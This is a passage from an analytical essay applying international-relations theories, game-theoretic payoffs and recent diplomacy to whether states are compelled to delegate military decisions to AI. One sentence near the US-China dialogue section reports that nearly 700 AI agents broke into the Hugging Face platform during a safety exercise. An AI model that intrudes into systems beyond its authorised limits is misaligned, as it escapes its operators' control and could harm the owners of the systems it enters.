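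On balance, the evidence suggests that China is competing hard to build and use AI, but not that its government is betting on superintelligence. This should reassure anyone who wants a crash programme because they believe China has one. The evidence says little about whether China will let software choose targets, because a country can automate its drones without any interest in general AI. A strategy of putting AI into every industry may even lead officials to delegate more decisions, for reasons unrelated to the United States.

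"Race" may be a poor word for even fierce competition. An article in Lawfare argues that military AI has no finish line. It adds that rivals quickly copy a leader's discoveries, so one competitor's faster progress can speed up everyone else's. No one could win such a competition once and then stop, though it could still be dangerous.

### A prophecy that may be fulfilling itself

The events since 2017 resemble the exchanges between ego and alter. China announced that it wanted to lead. American officials read this as a challenge, and from October 2022 they cut off China's supply of advanced chips. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how Chinese developers adapted by building models that need less computing, improving their software and using chips that the export rules still allowed. When DeepSeek released its capable R1 model in January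 2025, Sacks said it showed that the race was very competitive, so an effort to get round American restrictions became evidence for the belief behind them.

American statements also affect arguments inside China. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by declaring a race for global dominance. Transformer reports that the plan came out during an AI conference in Shanghai, where a Chinese participant said it made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety measures. Rendall and colleagues warn that even if China isn't racing now, it may feel compelled to if the American story of a race becomes widely accepted.

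A realist can explain the same history without a self-fulfilling prophecy. The world's two strongest states would have watched each other's AI whatever newspapers published, and China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. The remark from Shanghai is one person's impression. American alarm has plausibly strengthened those in Beijing who want to compete, but no one has shown that they would otherwise have lost the argument.

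### What realists answer

Dale Copeland (2000), in *The Constructivist Challenge to Structural Realism*, argued that Wendt neglected states' uncertainty about each other's present and future intentions. One state learns about another from its gestures, but the other may be pretending. Hitler, for example, signed a non-aggression pact with Poland in 1934 and invaded it in 1939.

Even sincere gestures show only what a government wants today, and, as Jervis conceded, its leaders can't bind their successors. Wendt himself accepts that much of a state's character forms at home rather than through dealings with other states, so North can't guarantee South's future intentions by treating it well. Copeland argues that constructivists explain what states have learned from the past, but a government planning its defences has to think about what others may do later.

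The objection shows why trust between states is always incomplete, but not how much fear is reasonable. Americans can't know what Britain or China will want in 2050, yet they don't prepare equally against both. Copeland could reply that China is stronger and more likely to become hostile. China's strength is a material fact, but the likelihood of its becoming hostile is a judgment about character that people base largely on past behaviour, which is Wendt's subject.

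Wendt also conceded in 1992 that a single predator, a state bent on conquest, can force all the others to look to their defences, however peaceful they are. In 1999 he wrote that Napoleon's France and Hitler's Germany had "forced status quo states to comply with Hobbesian norms". But he added in the 1992 article that the victims' past relations with one another still affect whether they resist together or alone. So a predator can force other states to respond but still leave them to choose how, whether with an alliance, a deeper bunker or automated weapons. A state that delegates decisions to AI is also not necessarily a predator, since it may only be short of officers.

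Fiammenghi (2018), in *Anarchy is what states make of it*, argues that Wendt's claim of the same name is true in a trivial sense and otherwise wrong. It is trivially true that states can change and that their relations are social rather than natural, and he says Waltz knew this. Waltz assumed only that competition continues unless all, or almost all, states become permanently peaceful, not that every state is selfish. Fiammenghi adds that the security dilemma gets worse over time. Realists never claimed that strangers expect the worst when they first meet, so Wendt's example of first contact with aliens doesn't refute them.

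Wendt's more ambitious claim is that states at any given time share a culture, and that this culture explains whether they fight. Fiammenghi accuses him of confusing shared ideas with shared norms. In May 1940, Belgians and Germans both knew that their countries were enemies. In Wendt's terms, they shared a Hobbesian culture, whose members are willing to threaten one another's life and liberty. But Belgium was defending itself and threatened nobody.

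Fiammenghi also thinks that history contradicts Wendt's dates. The supposedly restrained Lockean period after 1648 includes the wars of Louis XIV, the partitions of Poland, the conquest of colonial empires and two world wars. Wendt treats Napoleon and Hitler as temporary regressions, but both came close to dominating Europe, and their advances were temporary because other states defeated them. A country could also be aggressive in one decade and content in the next, as Prussia was. In a 2003 article, Wendt argued that a world state is inevitable because the system stays unstable as long as great powers can use violence without answering to anyone. Fiammenghi reads this as a return to Waltz.

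His criticism of the three cultures is convincing, because a label that covers both Belgium and Nazi Germany explains very little. But it weakens the argument about AI less. That argument depends only on what a few governments believe about each other and on evidence that those beliefs affect what they do, not on a culture that all states have shared for centuries. A point that scholars find trivial may also be new to a minister whose advisers keep saying that the race is inevitable.

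### A belief that no state can change alone

Suppose constructivists are right and only mutual suspicion keeps North and South delegating decisions to AI. North's president reads Wendt, is persuaded, and asks her generals whether she can now order restraint. They tell her that South still expects the worst and will go on delegating. At c = 1.5, North would get 0 by holding back and 0.5 by continuing to delegate. The suspicion may be a human creation, but the president has to take it as given when she decides.

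Merton's depositors are in the same position. Someone who knows that the bank is sound should still withdraw her money if she expects everyone else to withdraw theirs. To this extent, realists are right that calling a pressure "socially constructed" doesn't make it weaker.

But she can try to change South's belief, whereas she can't widen the strait. Suppose North holds back for one year, and returns to delegating if South doesn't follow. North loses 0.5 in that year. If South does follow, and both hold back for the next five years, North gains 2.5 a year, or 12.5 in all. The attempt is worth making if it has more than a 4 per cent chance of success. If a year's restraint would leave North open to an attack that lowered its payoff to −10, North would lose 10.5 and would need an 84 per cent chance. So how much a belief constrains a state depends on material conditions, above all on whether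 the state could survive being wrong.

The two kinds of pressure also call for different evidence. If missiles cross the strait in ten seconds, no change of opinion in either capital will give an officer time to think. If the pressure comes from a belief about what the rival is building, better intelligence might remove it, and so might examining who supplied the belief. In the late 1950s many Americans believed in a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By late 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviets had only a few intercontinental missiles. The United States had already started a large build-up by then, and continued it.

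Governments now protect banks from runs by insuring deposits, but states in anarchy have no such insurer. In 1907 the United States had no central bank or national deposit insurance, yet a few New York bankers led by J. P. Morgan helped stop a panic by agreeing to lend to threatened institutions. They succeeded partly because there were few of them and each could see that he would lose if the panic spread. Washington and Beijing are only two parties, but whether they see their interest as clearly may depend on whom they listen to, since some of the companies that warn of a race would lose contracts if it ended.

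## The liberal reply that institutions and domestic politics can relieve the pressure

Liberals think governments can restrain one another when they expect to keep dealing with one another. The New York bankers who stopped the panic of 1907 were similarly placed. They had dealt with one another for years and expected to continue, so each had a reason to pay his share of the rescue. In the missile game with c at zero, North and South both delegate because they decide only once. If they face the same decision every year, a government tempted to delegate has to consider how its rival will respond in later years.

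### How repeated dealings can sustain restraint

The political scientist Robert Axelrod tested this idea with a computer tournament, which he described in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). He asked game theorists for programs that would play the prisoner's dilemma against one another repeatedly. The simplest entry, tit for tat, won. It cooperates in the first round and then does whatever its opponent did in the previous round. Axelrod published the result and held a second tournament with 62 entries, and tit for tat won again. Although it can never outscore the opponent it is playing, it won overall because it did fairly well against almost every program, while programs designed to exploit others kept provoking retaliation.

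Axelrod found the same pattern in the trenches of the First World War. British and German battalions that faced each other for weeks often stopped shooting to kill, or shelled the same empty spot at the same hour each day, because either side could retaliate the next day. British headquarters ended many of these truces by ordering raids, which the men couldn't fake because a raid produced prisoners or casualties.

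Whether North and South can manage something similar depends on d, the weight a government gives the next round compared with the present one. At d = 0.9, a payoff next year counts for 90 per cent as much as the same payoff now. The weight is lower if leaders are impatient or doubt that there will be a next round.

Suppose North and South agree to leave launch decisions to their officers, and each will permanently delegate them to AI if it catches the other cheating. A state that keeps the agreement gets 3 in every round. One that cheats gets 4 at once and 2 in every later round, so compared with keeping the agreement, it gains 1 now and loses 1 in each later round. If a payoff of 1 in the next round is worth d today, the later losses are worth d + d² + d³ + … = d/(1 − d) today. Restraint holds if these losses are at least as large as the immediate gain of 1, which requires d ≥ (4 − 3)/(4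 − 2) = 0.5.

This calculation includes no world government, because the victim punishes the cheat. But restraint is only one possible outcome. If each government expects the other to delegate every year, neither gains by holding back alone, so mutual delegation can last just as long. The threat of punishment would also fail if a single year of delegation let South disarm North and keep its payoff of 4 for ever. In that case, no value of d would restrain South.

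Mistakes can also end restraint between two honest governments. Suppose both play tit for tat, and North wrongly concludes that South has delegated. North delegates in the next round, South responds by delegating in the round after that, and they continue to alternate. Each government's payoff switches between 4 and 0, averaging 2, the same as if both had delegated all along. A government that sometimes overlooks an offence can break the cycle, though it will occasionally leave real cheating unpunished.

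Kenneth Oye, introducing a set of studies of cooperation under anarchy in 1985, added that the number of players matters. If twenty states have promised restraint, it is harder to tell which has cheated. A state that handed decisions to AI to punish a cheater would also alarm the other eighteen.

In *After Hegemony* (1984), Robert Keohane accepted the realist premises that states look after themselves and that nobody enforces their agreements. He argued that governments miss deals that would benefit them all because they can't tell who will keep their word and because every negotiation takes time and effort. Used-car buyers, similarly, won't pay full price for a good car because they can't tell it from a bad one. Institutions can help governments agree in advance on what counts as cheating, collect information about one another, and meet regularly enough that breaking one agreement puts others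 at risk. Keohane also thought that open governments make better partners than secretive ones because others can see what they are doing.

### What inspection adds

The calculation above assumes that South's cheating is discovered after one round. If it stays hidden for n rounds, South gains 1 in each of those rounds and loses 1 in each later round. The gains are worth (1 − dⁿ)/(1 − d) today and the losses dⁿ/(1 − d), so restraint holds only if dⁿ is at least 0.5.

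| Rounds before cheating comes to light | Lowest d at which restraint holds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.79 |
| 6 | 0.89 |
| 12 | 0.94 |

A government with d = 0.9 will keep the agreement if its rival would discover cheating within six years, but one with d = 0.7 will cheat if it can stay hidden for two. Inspectors can therefore be useful without punishing anybody. If they cut the time that cheating stays hidden from three years to one, they make an agreement possible between governments that care much less about the future.

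Inspectors don't have to be infallible either. Suppose they have a chance q of detecting cheating in each round, however long it has gone on. Restraint then holds if d is at least 1/(1 + q). At q = 0.25 this threshold is 0.8, almost the same as if discovery were certain after three rounds.

The danger of delegating and the quality of inspection can partly replace each other, so two governments that fear their own software can rely on weaker inspection. With c at 0.5, cheating is less profitable, and dⁿ has to reach only 0.25. If cheating stays hidden for three rounds, d then has to be at least 0.63 instead of 0.79.

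### Why limits on delegation are hard to inspect

Outsiders can count launchers but can't see whether an officer or a program fires them. Even a site visit offers little lasting proof. Inspectors may watch an officer study the screen and approve a launch on Monday, but by Wednesday an engineer could have changed a setting on every launcher in the country so that the program fires without approval. South could hide the change for many rounds, perhaps until a war.

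A rule that only required human approval would also miss cases where approval means little, such as when an officer has three seconds to decide. To identify these cases, inspectors would need to know how much time and information the officer would have in a battle, which depends on what the enemy does.

An honest government also has trouble proving its honesty. It could show inspectors the software, but they might then learn how to fool it, like the enemy who tapes his lorries' roofs to make them look like ambulances. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is so rare because inspection intrusive enough to reveal cheating often reveals weaknesses that a rival could attack. AI has both of the features that Vaynman and Tristan Volpe said in 2023 make this problem worst. Its civilian and military versions look alike, and armed forces use it everywhere.

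Some proposals are meant to avoid this problem by keeping the software secret. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested that a weapon should record what its operator saw and ordered in each attack. A computer would turn the record into a short code, which would no longer match if anyone altered the record. The government would give the code to a treaty organisation and keep the record. If investigators later doubted that a person had ordered an attack, they could ask for the record of that attack and check it against the code. The method protects most secrets, but it works only after an attack. It also can't expose a record that was false when it was made, such as one that names an officer when software gave the order.

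Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth of the Center for a New American Security proposed in 2022 that governments limit weapons' physical features, which outsiders can see, instead of their software. For example, if every nuclear bomber had to carry a crew, an inspector could look for the cockpit. The crew could still follow whatever the computer recommends, however. Such rules work best where states care about a few large weapons and worst with cheap drones.

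Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI could help monitor arms agreements, for instance by searching more satellite pictures than analysts can. But pictures of a launcher won't show the software setting that the engineer changed. Storing South's warheads an hour's drive from its missiles may be more practical, because South would then gain less by changing the software.

### Promises that a state will later want to break

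Inspection also can't help if both sides foresee a danger that doesn't exist yet. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why states fight when war is costly to both and a settlement would leave both better off. One of his answers is the commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger may sincerely promise not to use its future strength to demand more, but it will have a strong incentive to break that promise once it has the strength.

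Suppose North and South dispute a strait that will earn $100 million a year for ten years. A war now would give the winner all of it and cost each side $10 million, and each has a 50 per cent chance of winning. War is therefore worth $490 million to each side, while an equal division would bring each $500 million. Now suppose that South is about to automate its missiles, which will raise its chance of winning to 90 per cent from the second year. A war then would be worth $800 million to South, so South will demand at least that much of the remaining $900 million. Even if South gives North all of the first year's income, North can count on no more than $200 million from peace, so it does better to attack now.

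South would gladly promise to keep dividing the income equally, since war would cost it money too, but no court could hold it to that promise. This problem depends heavily on the first premise of the compulsion claim, that states have no protector, and it arises even though neither side has misjudged or deceived the other.

But the problem arises only with a large and rapid shift in power. If automation raised South's chance of winning only to 55 per cent, peace could be worth up to $515 million to North, and it would have no reason to attack. Governments could therefore reduce the danger by agreeing to introduce new systems slowly. Rendall and colleagues also report a suggestion that general AI might one day let countries make binding commitments, though a government would first have to trust the machine that bound it. And a North that fears South's automation might attack rather than copy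 it, bombing the factory while its own officers keep making every decision.

Caring about the future can also make agreements harder to reach, as Fearon argued in 1998. Governments that care a lot about the future have more reason to keep an agreement, but they also have more reason to hold out for better terms, because they will live with those terms for longer. Negotiators might accept an imperfect ratio of drones if the limit would last one year, but if it would last thirty, each side may prefer to wait until the other gives in, and both go on building drones in the meantime.

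### Who decides what a state wants

All these calculations begin with payoffs of 4, 3 and 2, as if what a state wants were fixed. Andrew Moravcsik objected to this assumption in *Taking Preferences Seriously* (1997). He argued that individuals and private groups are the basic actors in politics, that every government represents some of them better than others, and that what a state wants depends on which groups its government represents. Whether two states come into conflict then depends on whether what they want is compatible. Moravcsik thought Keohane had conceded too much to realists by taking states' interests as given and asking only how institutions could serve them.

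Suppose three groups in North have an interest in automated missiles: the company that sells the software, the officers who would lose authority to it, and the people on the coast who would suffer from a false alarm. If only the company can reach the minister, he may give little weight to the danger of an accident, and he will see a prisoner's dilemma. If the coast elects the deciding members of parliament, c rises in his calculations and he will see an assurance game, even though nothing has changed in South or in the balance of power.

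The American record at the United Nations gives Moravcsik some support. In 2024 the United States voted for a General Assembly resolution on military AI. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the country voted against a similar one a year later. Its delegation warned of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". The presidency had changed hands between the votes, while the distribution of power had barely shifted. Klare connects the change in position with President Trump's call for American dominance in AI and with technology executives' dislike of international controls.

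A realist can reply that a state can vote for a resolution without giving anything up, and that American administrations of both parties have wanted to stay ahead of China. Moravcsik's theory also does not guarantee restraint, since domestic groups can make a government less cautious as well as more. A state whose policy changes with each election is also a poor partner for a long agreement. Beijing has to consider how long any American promise will last, which lowers the d in its own calculations.

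### Relative gains

In *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988), the realist Joseph Grieco accused liberals of worrying only about cheating. He argued that a state may refuse an agreement that everyone would keep, because its partner would gain more and might later use that advantage against it. His formula for a state's satisfaction is V − k(W − V), where V is its own payoff, W is its partner's, and k measures how much the state minds a gap in its partner's favour.

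Suppose a limit on automated missiles would give North 3 and South 5, because South has plenty of officers to replace the software. Without a limit, each would get 2. North would gain 1 in absolute terms from the limit, but South would end up 2 ahead. If k is the weight North puts on that gap, North values the agreement at 3 − 2k. When k is above 0.5, this is less than the 2 North gets without a limit, so it refuses.

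Concern about relative gains makes even an agreement that benefits both states equally harder to keep. A state that cheats alone gets 4 and leaves its rival with 0, so its satisfaction is 4 + 4k, where k is the weight it puts on the gap between them. The weight it must put on the future to show restraint rises from 0.5 to (1 + 4k)/(2 + 4k), which is 0.75 when k is 0.5. A government that values being ahead of its rival therefore needs to be more patient, or more closely inspected, to keep its word.

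In 1991 the political scientists Duncan Snidal and Robert Powell each published a reply to Grieco. Snidal showed that relative gains matter much less when there are many states, since a country that falls slightly behind one partner may pull ahead of several others. Powell argued that k, a state's sensitivity to relative gains, isn't fixed. In his account, states worry about a rival's larger gain when the rival could use it in a war worth fighting, and much less when war would be too damaging to be worthwhile.

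Snidal's answer helps little with the United States and China, because they are only two states and each measures itself mainly against the other. Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that America was far ahead in AI and meant to keep its lead, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). Powell's answer helps more. If both countries could retaliate with nuclear weapons after any attack, a modest gap in drones or planning software would not let either conquer the other. But neither government is sure whether AI might one day threaten that ability to retaliate.

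Negotiators can also adjust a bargain to make the gains more equal. If South has more officers, it could accept a lower limit on its launchers. But each adjustment gives both sides more to argue about, and Fearon showed that states have good reason to argue over the terms of an agreement they expect to last.

### Pledges and votes on nuclear weapons

Governments have made many statements about AI since 2023, but few binding promises. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. States that ratify it must protect human rights when their public authorities use AI. This could affect a benefits agency that refuses claims automatically, but the treaty does not cover national defence.

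In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi, meeting in Lima, affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They signed no treaty and arranged no inspections. Their statement covered the decision itself, but not the early-warning and planning systems a president would rely on to make it.

In December 2025 the General Assembly went further, voting 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to call for human control and oversight of all nuclear "command, control and communications systems", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Six of the nine opponents have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. General Assembly resolutions are generally not legally binding, but they can help establish norms, as Arab News' *Three Pakistan-backed UN arms control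 resolutions pass amid Indian, Israeli opposition* notes.

Governments that disagree about much else in nuclear policy agree in principle that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, so the six votes should not be read as a wish to automate nuclear war. Britain, France and the United States had themselves promised in 2022 to keep human control over every action critical to that decision. India, which was not among the opponents, told a UN debate in October 2026 that humans should make the decision, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

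The nuclear states have not agreed to let anyone check whether humans control their weapons. In December 2026 the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on them to ensure human control. All nine nuclear states boycotted the conference, as WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* reports. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep a pledge of human control. Still, most of these governments probably want humans to make the decision anyway, since no leader gains by letting a program start a nuclear war. A promise that states would keep anyway needs little inspection, but it is also little evidence that institutions can hold states to promises they would rather break.

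### The summit on military AI

Governments have also discussed wider military uses of AI at the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending signed a declaration, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). Its 20 principles include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later listed 45 countries, including the nuclear powers Britain, France and Pakistan.

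Earlier summit documents had broader support. The Singapore international studies school RSIS (2026) reports that more than 50 countries backed the first summit's document in 2023 and more than 60 backed the second's in 2024. It adds that the A Coruña text is the first that neither the United States nor China has endorsed.

The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, explained the reluctance in realist terms. Dawn quotes him as saying that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma", because they want responsible limits but don't want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries do. He thought the speed of Russia and China made it urgent both to develop AI and to work on its responsible use. Several attendees and delegates mentioned another reason for hesitation, the tension between the United States and its European allies, which is separate from the rivalry with Russia or China.

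His explanation would be more convincing if signing had constrained the signatories. The declaration is non-binding, as *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens* (Pandey, 2026) points out, and a signatory remains free to automate whatever it likes. Ukraine signed in the middle of a war in which it depends heavily on drones. Since refusing such a text brings no military advantage, the American and Chinese refusals are better evidence of what the two governments want others to believe, or of their dislike of being told what to do, than of compulsion. The text also leaves room for delegation. It opens by recognising that AI can support "more timely and better-informed decision-making" in war (REAIM, 2026).

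### The talks on autonomous weapons

The talks most likely to produce a binding rule take place in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years. They decide by consensus, so a single government can stop a proposal all the others accept. Human Rights Watch (2024) says India, Israel, Russia and the United States have repeatedly used the consensus requirement to prevent negotiations on a treaty.

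By September 2026 the talks had produced a common text. The Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 countries had agreed to it (The Express Tribune, 2026), although the head of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text. Human Rights Watch (2026) counted 76 states in favour of moving on to a binding treaty. In October, 163 states supported a General Assembly committee's call to negotiate an instrument. The Red Cross cited this figure after the convention's review conference in November.

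That conference ran from 16 November until the early hours of the 21st. Russia dragged out the talks to prevent tougher limits, and the United States also opposed binding rules, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), which relies on Guardian reporting. More than 100 states wanted a treaty. The parties gave their group of experts two years to draw up an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the secretary-general had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

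The decision requires governments to keep talking but doesn't restrict any weapons. The existing laws of war still apply, including the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians, but those laws don't require a person to approve each attack.

Supporters of a treaty could avoid the veto. Stop Killer Robots (2026) explains that the UN secretary-general must convene a negotiating conference if a majority of the convention's parties, at least 65, agree to one. Seventy of the 76 states that Human Rights Watch counted are parties, so they may have the majority they need. But a treaty binds only the states that join it. If Russia and the United States stayed out, Poland or South Korea would have to decide whether to accept limits that Russia or North Korea had refused. An agreement among many countries is hard to police, as Oye points out, but one that leaves out a few powerful countries may not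 protect those that sign.

In November 2026 Russia won a UN committee vote, by 79 to 57 with 42 abstentions, for its own resolution on sharing AI with developing countries. CNews reports that the resolution expressly excludes military use. The Russian government seems willing to let the UN discuss other countries' technological advantages while keeping its own weapons off the agenda, which is roughly what Grieco would expect.

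### The American and Chinese dialogue

When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Trump prefers the name "super intelligence" and that the White House said the dialogue would meet by November. The Chinese government called it an AI dialogue and said the next exchange would be in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions, which otherwise contain the same promises.

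In a speech reported on 11 November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the AI dialogue with China had been established. He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command". The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported his remarks in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), but mentioned no meeting held under the new arrangement.

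Neither government has accepted a limit on delegation. They have promised to talk and to set up a channel, which could still help keep mistakes from ending restraint between states that deal with each other repeatedly. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. If they had broken into a Chinese power company instead, Beijing might have mistaken the accident for an attack and retaliated. An early and credible warning from Washington could have prevented that.

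A government can give such a warning only if it knows about the accident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first need rules requiring their companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that the relationship allows. He said the United States is ahead, but China is near enough to believe that it can catch up. This is a mild form of the relative-gains problem, and it affects an incident channel less than almost anything else the two countries could discuss, because a warning about a runaway program gives neither side a lead.

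According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the two governments announced the channel without saying when it would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what information each side would share. Until they settle those questions, a Chinese official who finds an American AI agent in a hospital's network can't know whether Washington has promised to tell him about it.

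## What it means to say that a state is forced

The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called military AI a prisoner's dilemma because a state that restrained itself alone might lose by it. Mearsheimer sounds stricter when he writes that states in anarchy have no choice but to compete. A minister who says that a neighbour's drones have forced him to buy his own could mean what either of them means, or something else. There are at least four possibilities:

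1. Unavoidable: it will happen whatever the government decides.
2. Best available: the government could do something else, but every alternative is worse.
3. Needed for survival: every alternative seriously threatens the state's existence as an independent country.
4. Felt: the leaders believe they have no choice, rightly or wrongly.

Physical compulsion is rare in politics, and it usually follows a free decision. Once a navy sends an uncrewed submarine out of radio range, nobody ashore can tell it what to attack, so the navy has to delegate that decision to the machine. But the admiral who sent the submarine could have kept it in port.

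Hollis and Smith (1992) describe an extreme structural view on which whole foreign policies are unavoidable. On this view, it doesn't matter what leaders think, because George Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev merely represented the forces that brought them to office, and an observer could have predicted the outcome. Neither Waltz nor Mearsheimer goes that far. When they write that a state is compelled to do something, they nearly always mean that it will suffer if it resists.

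### The burning house

Arnold Wolfers, whom Jervis, in *Theories of International Relations*, counts among the classical realists, illustrated compulsion with an example in *Discord and Collaboration* (1962). Several very different people are inside a house that catches fire. The danger is plain and they want to live, so nearly all of them will run for the exits, and an observer can explain why without studying their characters. If the house is merely overheated, one person opens a window, another complains and a third does nothing, and an observer would have to know them to predict these responses.

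The people in Wolfers's burning house are forced to leave only in the sense that staying threatens their survival. They could still stay, and a father may go back upstairs for his child, but the explanation works because almost everyone puts survival first. A state whose missiles could be destroyed within ten seconds of a warning may be in the same position. A state whose neighbour issues building permits faster is like the people in Wolfers's overheated house, and to predict what it will do we need to know about its ministers, unions and budget.

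A rival's AI may force a government to respond without determining how, just as a fire forces people out of a house without determining which door they use. But the comparison is imperfect, because a state that hurries to arm itself may increase the danger by alarming the neighbour it fears, while people who flee a fire don't make it worse.

### Inevitable or indispensable

The claim that power leaves states no choice is at least as old as Thucydides. In 416 BC Athens sent an army to Melos, a small island that wanted to stay out of the war between Athens and Sparta. In Thucydides' account, the Athenian generals told the Melians not to argue about justice, because people rule wherever they can by a necessity of nature. They added that Athens' subjects would think it weak if it left Melos alone. The Melians refused to submit, and Athens besieged the island, killed the men and enslaved the women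 and children.

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the American philosopher Michael Walzer replied that "necessary" can mean either inevitable or indispensable to some end, and that the generals moved from one meaning to the other. The killing was not inevitable, because Athenians voted on such things and could change their minds. Eleven years earlier they had condemned all the men of Mytilene, a rebellious city, to death. The next day they debated again, reversed the decision, and sent a second ship, which arrived just in time to stop the executions.

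That leaves the claim that Athens had to destroy Melos to keep its empire. Walzer thought this avoided the question of whether Athens had to keep its empire, which some Athenians doubted. It also assumed that the generals knew the empire would fall if Melos stayed free. They couldn't have known that, and Athens lost the empire twelve years later even though it had destroyed Melos. The generals were guessing at risks, and other Athenians could dispute the guess, propose a different policy or ask whether avoiding the risk justified a massacre.

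An official who says his country must delegate decisions to AI likewise has to say what goal requires delegation, how likely the country is to miss that goal without it, and what else might achieve it. Avoiding conquest and staying ahead of China are both possible goals, but they justify very different risks.

In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, Waltz treats even power as a means that may be useful, and writes that in crucial situations states are ultimately concerned with security. Too little strength may invite an attack, but too much may prompt other states to arm and join forces, so sensible leaders want an appropriate amount. Any AI system that adds to a state's power is therefore indispensable if power is the aim, but if the aim is security, a system that frightens the neighbours into an alliance may make the state less secure.

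### What Waltz claimed for structure

Waltz gave anarchy a larger role than almost anyone, but he was careful about what it could explain. In a 2000 article, he considers why NATO survived the Cold War when realists had predicted that it would break up. He says they were wrong because they underestimated American folly, and adds, "Structures shape and shove; they do not determine the actions of states." He thought that a state stronger than all the others could decide whether to go along with structural pressure, with little to fear in the short run. He also writes that states are "free to disregard the imperatives of power", provided they expect to suffer for it.

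His example of a hard choice was Japan, which had the wealth of a great power but no nuclear weapons. He called this a structural anomaly and doubted that Japan could sustain it for long beside nuclear-armed neighbours. He called the choice "a constrained one", but not impossible. Twenty-five years later Japan still had no nuclear weapons, having found an alternative in American protection.

Waltz was blunter when the political scientist Colin Elman asked whether neorealism could explain the foreign policies of particular states. In *International Politics Is Not Foreign Policy*, Waltz (1996) replied, "My old horse cannot run the course". He thought a theory like his could explain what a state does only when outside pressures outweigh the state's own inclinations, "which seldom happens". The compulsion claim is about what particular states will do once their rivals delegate, so Waltz's theory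 does not support it without separate evidence that outside pressures would outweigh those states' own inclinations.

Mearsheimer (2009), in *Reckless States and Realism*, thinks Waltz concedes too much by allowing that states can act foolishly and relying on the system to punish them. If great powers are often foolish, Mearsheimer argues, there is little reason to expect them to balance against an aggressor in time. Britain, France, the Soviet Union and the United States failed to do so in the 1930s. He also argues that folly makes the world more dangerous for sensible states. A government that may face a reckless rival, and can't count on its allies to be wise, has good reason to seek a large margin of power and even to consider preventive war.

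This argument can support delegation. A neighbour that rashly hands its missiles to unreliable software is more dangerous than a prudent one, and a government can't assume that its neighbour will act sensibly. However, adopting equally unreliable software would do nothing to prevent an accidental launch. Mearsheimer's reasoning supports being strong, but it leaves open whether copying a neighbour's mistake makes a state stronger.

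He ends by suggesting that Waltz's theory is most valuable as advice about how states should behave. Glaser, a defensive realist, described his own theory the same way, because he thought states too often fail to act rationally. If so, "a state must delegate" is advice, like a doctor's "you must stop smoking". The advice may be excellent, but the doctor gives it because the patient could keep smoking. *Statesmanship and Theoretical Generalization*, a 2010 article in the journal *Polity*, objects that structural realists and constructivists both start from what constrains human choice, and so have little to offer a policymaker who has to choose.

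### What each school asserts

Offensive realists claim that great powers must compete to survive, assuming they think clearly. Defensive realists claim this only for states in dangerous situations, such as one whose forces wouldn't survive a surprise attack. Liberals can agree that every alternative to delegating is worse in a single round of the missile game when c is zero. But they deny that governments have to play only one round, and a payoff of 0 could represent either the loss of a fishing ground or conquest. Constructivists try to explain why leaders feel compelled. Wendt attributed much of that feeling to what states have learned to expect of one another.

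*Notes on Waltz*, a set of lecture notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, uses Thomas Hobbes to illustrate two ways to resist a theory that draws large conclusions from a few assumptions. Hobbes argued that people without a government would live in a state of war and could escape it only by submitting to an absolute ruler. Some critics, following John Locke, started from roughly the same assumptions but argued that a limited government would be enough. Others, following Rousseau, said that Hobbes had described people as one kind of society had made them. Defensive realists and most liberals respond to the claim that anarchy forces states to act as they do in the same way Locke's followers responded to Hobbes, by arguing that a state has more than one safe policy even under anarchy. Constructivists respond as Rousseau's followers did, by asking how states came to be so afraid.

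### A middle power and its neighbour's drones

Suppose East, a country of 12 million people, has a larger neighbour, West. West has just fielded drones that choose their own targets. East's cabinet considers four policies for the next ten years. The figures are invented, and a real cabinet would have to guess at them.

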